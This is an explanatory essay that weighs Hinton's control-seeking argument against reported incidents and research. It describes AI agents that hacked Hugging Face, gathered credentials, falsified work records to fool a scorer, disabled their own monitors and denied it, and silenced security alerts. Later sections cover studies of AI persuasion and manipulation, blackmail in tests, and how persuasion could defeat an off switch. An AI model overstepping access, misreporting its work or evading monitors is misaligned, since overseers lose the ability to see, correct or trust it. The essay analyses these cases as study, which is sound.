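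Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. Four days later, OpenAI said its own agents were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. His comment does not settle what the agents were trying to achieve.

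METR found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored, although early reports described the aim as stealing test solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have received full marks by handing in their flags, without attacking another company.

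### Cooperation and concealment

Ma reports that Hinton told the Atlantic the agents had worked out how to collaborate, and had conspired to deceive human researchers and hide what they had done. He is right about the collaboration. One agent coordinated hundreds of others and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the work assignments. Agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing a shared plan, and eventually signed some messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. They were also often clumsy. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, then went ahead when none of them answered.

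The concealment was real, but Hinton's description of it doesn't match what METR found. At least a fifth of the agents whose records METR examined showed clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% falsified some entries, all apparently in small tests. In the cases METR saw, agents that gave a reason for tampering always said it was to fool the automated scorer, never people. The agents discussed the cheating openly in their reasoning, which they made little effort to disguise.

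This distinction matters more for understanding motive than for safety, since a false record misleads anyone who relies on it, whatever the agent's motive. METR also relied heavily on AI tools that made mistakes, and it cannot rule out having missed more sophisticated tampering. Even so, its findings describe agents cheating in an exam, whereas Hinton's account suggests a plot against the people in charge.

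The computer scientist Ben Goertzel went too far in the other direction when he said, in Egan's *Godfather of AI* (August 2026), that rogue agents "didn't know they're cheating" and were "just trying to complete their goals". METR's report, published later that month, confirms much of the second remark but contradicts the first. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and most joined anyway. One noted that it was "arguably unauthorized" and then continued, "Yet goal solution."

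Some agents refused. OpenAI quotes one that saw others breaking into Hugging Face and wrote "clearly unethical. We won't." Another objected to running unauthorised code on the company's systems, but it took a fellow agent's "GO", posted with a six-minute deadline, as authorisation and carried on. The move from step 4 to step 5 depends on whether anything outweighs the usefulness of control, and the second agent's objection did so only until another agent told it to proceed.

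### Access for a task and lasting control

Nobody had told the agents to get onto the internet, collect passwords or study the scorer, so step 2 holds for these systems. OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. During a training run that contributed to the main model involved, cheating became more common, including probing the systems around a task, and the training reinforced it. OpenAI also thinks the unauthorised messaging grew out of training that taught agents to work in teams. On this account, the agents did not have to work out for themselves that access is useful, because training had already rewarded them for getting it.

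Persistence at an impossible task explains most of what followed. OpenAI has described the same persistence in another model that could work towards an objective for long periods. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, including by looking for ways out of its restricted environment.

Persistence and control-seeking are not really rival explanations, however, because Hinton argues that an agent seeks control because it is persisting with another goal. Control-seeking would be distinguishable from persistence if an agent tried to keep power after its task no longer needed it, or tried to stop people from taking that power back. The leading coordinator seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face after finding no link to its own task, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may just have run out of time. The remaining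 agents responded weakly when Hugging Face locked them out, which suggests they were not seeking lasting control. Some decided to wait for access to return, and one told the others that its password no longer worked.

However, OpenAI found that some agents had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and begun to gather access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is the closest the record comes to step 5, because the agents treated access as a general-purpose resource. Between 13 and 19 July, agents also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI does not explain in its summary what they wanted the access for, so that week's activity is harder to attribute to one test.

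The agents' attitude to survival fits Hinton's argument less well. Some volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chances on the test so that others could learn from the results, and several crashed or ended their own runs this way. An agent has less reason to protect itself when many near-identical copies share its aim. If staying alive is a subgoal here, it may belong to the group more than to any single agent.

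Agents have gained access to other people's systems on a large scale to get through a test. Nobody has clearly observed them seeking lasting control. This is only modestly reassuring, because these agents had limited budgets and ran for a few days at most. They had little use for power that would outlast the test, and a weak agent has good reason not to try to take control when it would probably fail. An agent with a goal that takes years to achieve would be a better test of Hinton's claim.

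### Agents that turned off their monitors

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily its models would compromise computer systems while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that surround the public version of ChatGPT. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.0% on a test that recreated the conditions of the break-in, according to Transformer. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had worked with METR, was not encouraged that specific kinds of misbehaviour had dropped from a high rate to almost nothing. Developers who know exactly which behaviour a test measures can train a model to stop it without changing its cause. These tests measure cheating and hacking, which are related to self-preservation and power-seeking but distinct from them.

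In October 2026 an Astra agent misbehaved in a different way while moving a program for OpenAI. It removed the program's monitoring, which was there to catch misbehaving agents, to match the code it was copying from. It then told the user that it had not removed the monitoring. Three days before OpenAI found this, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol had turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team while repairing a testing system. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the workplace chat, and it treated this as a reason to silence the alerts. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards. AFP's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several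 other cases.

OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no "satisfying explanation". It had not decided whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. Over-eagerness fits the silenced alerts well, since the agent stretched a real instruction much too far. It also explains why the Astra agent removed its monitor, but not why it denied doing so. The agent could have been mistaken about its own work, as AI agents sometimes are, or trying to hide what it had done, and one false statement is not enough evidence to tell which.

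An earlier OpenAI post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, reported no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. A commenter on LessWrong objected that this was inconsistent with evidence later in the post, and suggested that OpenAI perhaps meant only that the models had no longer-term goals. The October cases raise the same difficulty. Hinton counts the ability to stop a system as part of control. People are less able to stop an agent they cannot see, so they lose some control when it removes a monitor, whatever its reason.

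OpenAI is developing tests of whether its models tend to evade monitoring. The most informative tests would give an agent an easy chance to remove a monitor when doing so wouldn't help with its task. An agent that was merely over-eager to finish the task would leave the monitor alone, while one that had come to value freedom from oversight would be more likely to remove it.

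## Whether training on human writing makes AI an expert manipulator

At EmTech, Will Douglas Heaven told Hinton that when a chatbot made him uncomfortable, he just closed his laptop. This was a familiar objection to step 6, that a machine without a body cannot stop anyone from switching it off. Hinton replied that a system that had read Machiavelli and every novel could get people to pull the levers for it. In Coconote's transcript, he compares people to a two-year-old who is asked to choose between peas and cauliflower and doesn't realise they could have neither. Brown also quotes him saying that someone who can manipulate people can "invade a building in Washington" without going there, presumably alluding to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

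He gave the same answer on the television programme 60 Minutes that October. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, presents it as Hinton's explanation of how an AI would keep people from switching it off. TechRadar's *AI pioneer warns that machines are better at emotional manipulation* quotes Hinton saying in 2025 that AI learned emotional manipulation "just from trying to predict the next word" in documents on the web, because people manipulate each other a lot.

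Hinton argues that an AI could gain control using only words. His argument combines four claims: models learn manipulative techniques from text, they persuade better than people do, their advantage grows as they become more capable, and they would use it to gain control. Most experiments measure only persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or does, and not manipulation, which means doing so by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment.

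### Do models know how to manipulate?

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured a model's use of manipulative techniques separately from whether those techniques worked. They studied 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, while others read cards that argued for one side. The model always had a hidden goal, such as steering someone towards a riskier fund. The researchers also instructed it to use manipulative techniques in one version, and not to deceive anyone in the other.

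In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when it had instructions to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Appeals to fear and guilt were among the most common techniques. This supports Hinton's first claim, since the model could use these techniques and sometimes did so without being told to.

However, the techniques did not reliably work. The model usually changed more minds than the cards did on policy and finance, but instructing it to manipulate people made no detectable difference on most measures. It tended to be less successful when it appealed to fear and guilt, and more successful when it maligned other people. These are only correlations, and a model may resort to guilt because it is already failing to persuade.

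*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) describes a smaller trial in which 233 people made hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with the help of AI agents, some of which had hidden incentives. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), such agents could steer people towards harmful choices even without being told which tactics to use.

Hinton also says people won't notice being manipulated. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested this by asking 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book to receive. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When people used a search engine that ranked those books near the top, 22.4% chose one, barely more than chance. A chatbot told to promote them raised this to 61.2%, and only 22.3% of its users reported noticing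 any bias. When the chatbot was also told to hide its intent, 14.6% noticed, but the share who chose a sponsored book fell to 40.7%, which cut the chatbot's lead over the search engine by about half.

The comparison with the toddler fits these results only partly. A chatbot that merely showed the sponsored books first, which is the closest equivalent to choosing which vegetables to offer, did not do significantly better than the search engine. When the researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of their book, more than 60% took it, much as a toddler might refuse both the peas and the cauliflower once told that he could.

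### AI against human persuaders

In the remarks TechRadar reports, Hinton cited research showing that AI was as good as a person at manipulating someone, and better if both could see the target's Facebook page. He probably meant an experiment by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, first released as *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) and published in its final version as *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025).

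Their 900 participants each had a short, timed debate with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see six facts about the participant, including age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants agreed more with their opponent afterward were 81.2% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the facts, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The same facts did not detectably help human opponents.

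Hinton remembered the pattern correctly, but the evidence for part of it has since weakened. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reported that the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal facts was not statistically significant (P = 0.07, not 0.04). GPT-4 still beat people when it had the facts, but the experiment no longer shows that the facts were the reason. "Manipulating" is also a strong word for what GPT-4 did, since it relied mostly on logic and factual knowledge, while its human rivals told more stories.

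A wider survey of the early evidence, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found no advantage for AI. It combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, and the average difference between AI and human persuaders was only 0.02 standard deviations. But the results varied a lot between studies, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message rather than a conversation.

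Human persuaders in many of these experiments had little reason to try hard. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success. Some of the 1,242 participants took a ten-question quiz and earned money for correct answers. A human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and humans 59.9% of the time. The gap was wider when the persuader argued for a wrong answer (45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans). In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the first study's humans, but it was more persuasive when arguing for wrong answers.

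Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI models against the toughest human opponents so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. People rated a UK policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat. Compared with a chat about something neutral, the AI models shifted opinions by about 13 points, elite debaters by 8.3, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary people by 4.7. The debaters, who included four world champions, had helped choose the issues and had spent about eight paid hours preparing.

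Hinton's second claim therefore holds for recent models in text conversations with strangers. It may not hold in person, or against a friend the listener already trusts.

### Where the advantage comes from

The AI models' advantage over the debaters came largely from speed. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results. Limiting the AI to human speed and message length eliminated its lead over the coached debaters and reduced the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12.

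An AI seeking control would have no reason to slow down, so its speed is a real advantage. But Machiavelli did not teach sending 294 words at a time, so this advantage fits poorly with Hinton's explanation that AI learns manipulation from human writing.

The largest study of what makes conversational AI persuasive, later published in Science, also suggests that the quantity of information matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. They measured opinion change in percentage points and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims.

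| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | +1.59 | Higher when post-training is the same |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 in place of August 2024 | +3.50 | 12.5 points fewer accurate claims |
| Choosing the reply predicted to persuade most (open models) | +2.32 | 2.2 points fewer accurate claims |
| Training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26, not significant | 4.9 points more accurate claims |
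| Instructions to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | 62% accurate, against 78% with other instructions (March 2025 GPT-4o) |
| Information about the listener | +0.43 | – |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the further training that teaches a text-predicting model to follow instructions. That difference had a larger effect than a hundredfold increase in compute would, which the study's trend puts at about 3.2 points. Personalisation, the part of Hinton's Facebook remark that sounds most sinister, added less than half a point.

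Hinton says AI learned manipulation "by example", and the study in the fourth row of the table comes closest to testing this. Hackenburg and colleagues trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, but the models did not become significantly more persuasive. The researchers had more success when they trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion, generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. With this method, a small model that could run on a laptop was roughly as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The test is indirect, because the examples were conversations with AI, not novels. Still, feedback about what works seems to teach persuasion better than imitation does, and a developer has to supply that feedback deliberately.

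Hinton is partly right that AI's persuasive skill comes from human writing. Models get much of their knowledge and fluency from predicting human text, and they need both to produce 37 relevant claims in one conversation. But telling models to provide information made them more persuasive than telling them to use any of several techniques from psychology. Some of those techniques, such as recasting an argument in terms of the listener's moral values, worked less well than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

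Accuracy usually fell as persuasion rose. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16.0%. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since instructing one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. They look more like a by-product of making so many claims. They would still mislead people, though this is not quite manipulation, which involves deceiving someone on purpose. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people mostly couldn't tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate, and that inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones.

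The evidence for Hinton's third claim, that the advantage grows with capability, is mixed. Larger models were only slightly more persuasive, gaining 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued, gaining another ten points would take about two million times as much compute. A superintelligence might be much more persuasive if it found methods that no current model uses, but these figures give no particular reason to expect that.

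### From opinions to actions

An AI with the goal of staying on has to affect what people do, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures.

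Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, while a mixture of all the strategies, including emotional appeals and requests for small commitments that led to larger ones, raised it by 23.7. This result fits Hinton's explanation better, because novels and political history contain plenty of such tactics. However, the differences were modest, and every strategy increased signing.

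The AI got signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause. Hinton's Washington example has the same limitation, since most people who stormed the Capitol already believed the election was stolen. Persuading the engineers who run an AI to leave it on against their own judgment would be a different task.

Getting people to give away money is a slightly harder test of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate some of it to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The AI's effect on political opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect disappeared.

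The quiz comes closest to making people act against their interests, because wrong answers cost them money. When Claude argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 55.1%, compared with 70.2% for people who took the quiz alone. But someone who doesn't know the answer to a trivia question has little reason to reject a wrong one. Liu and colleagues also found that people became more wary. Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point per question, mostly because people stopped following it towards wrong answers. After people had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its later advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Unlike the toddler in Hinton's analogy, some of these adults noticed within ten questions that they were being misled.

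Short experiments cannot settle whether an AI could talk someone into a serious mistake. Researchers can't ethically cause real harm, so the stakes stay small, such as a pound, a petition or a book. Participants are also paid for their attention, which few people would give a political chatbot at home. But an AI that works with someone for a year could build more trust than a stranger can in 14 minutes, and nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off.

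The researchers chose the goals in these experiments, so the results give almost no support to Hinton's fourth claim, that AI would use persuasion to gain control. In Anthropic's tests, some models resorted to blackmail without instructions, but making a threat takes much less skill than changing someone's mind.

Whether persuasion could defeat an off switch also depends on how many people the AI has to persuade. Suppose it needs help from only one of 300 people who have the right password, and each has a 1% chance of giving in. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If instead any one of five people can switch the AI off, and it has a 50% chance of talking each of them out of it, its chance of persuading all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Real people don't decide independently, because engineers on the same team may all fall for the same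 argument, or one who sees through it can warn the others.
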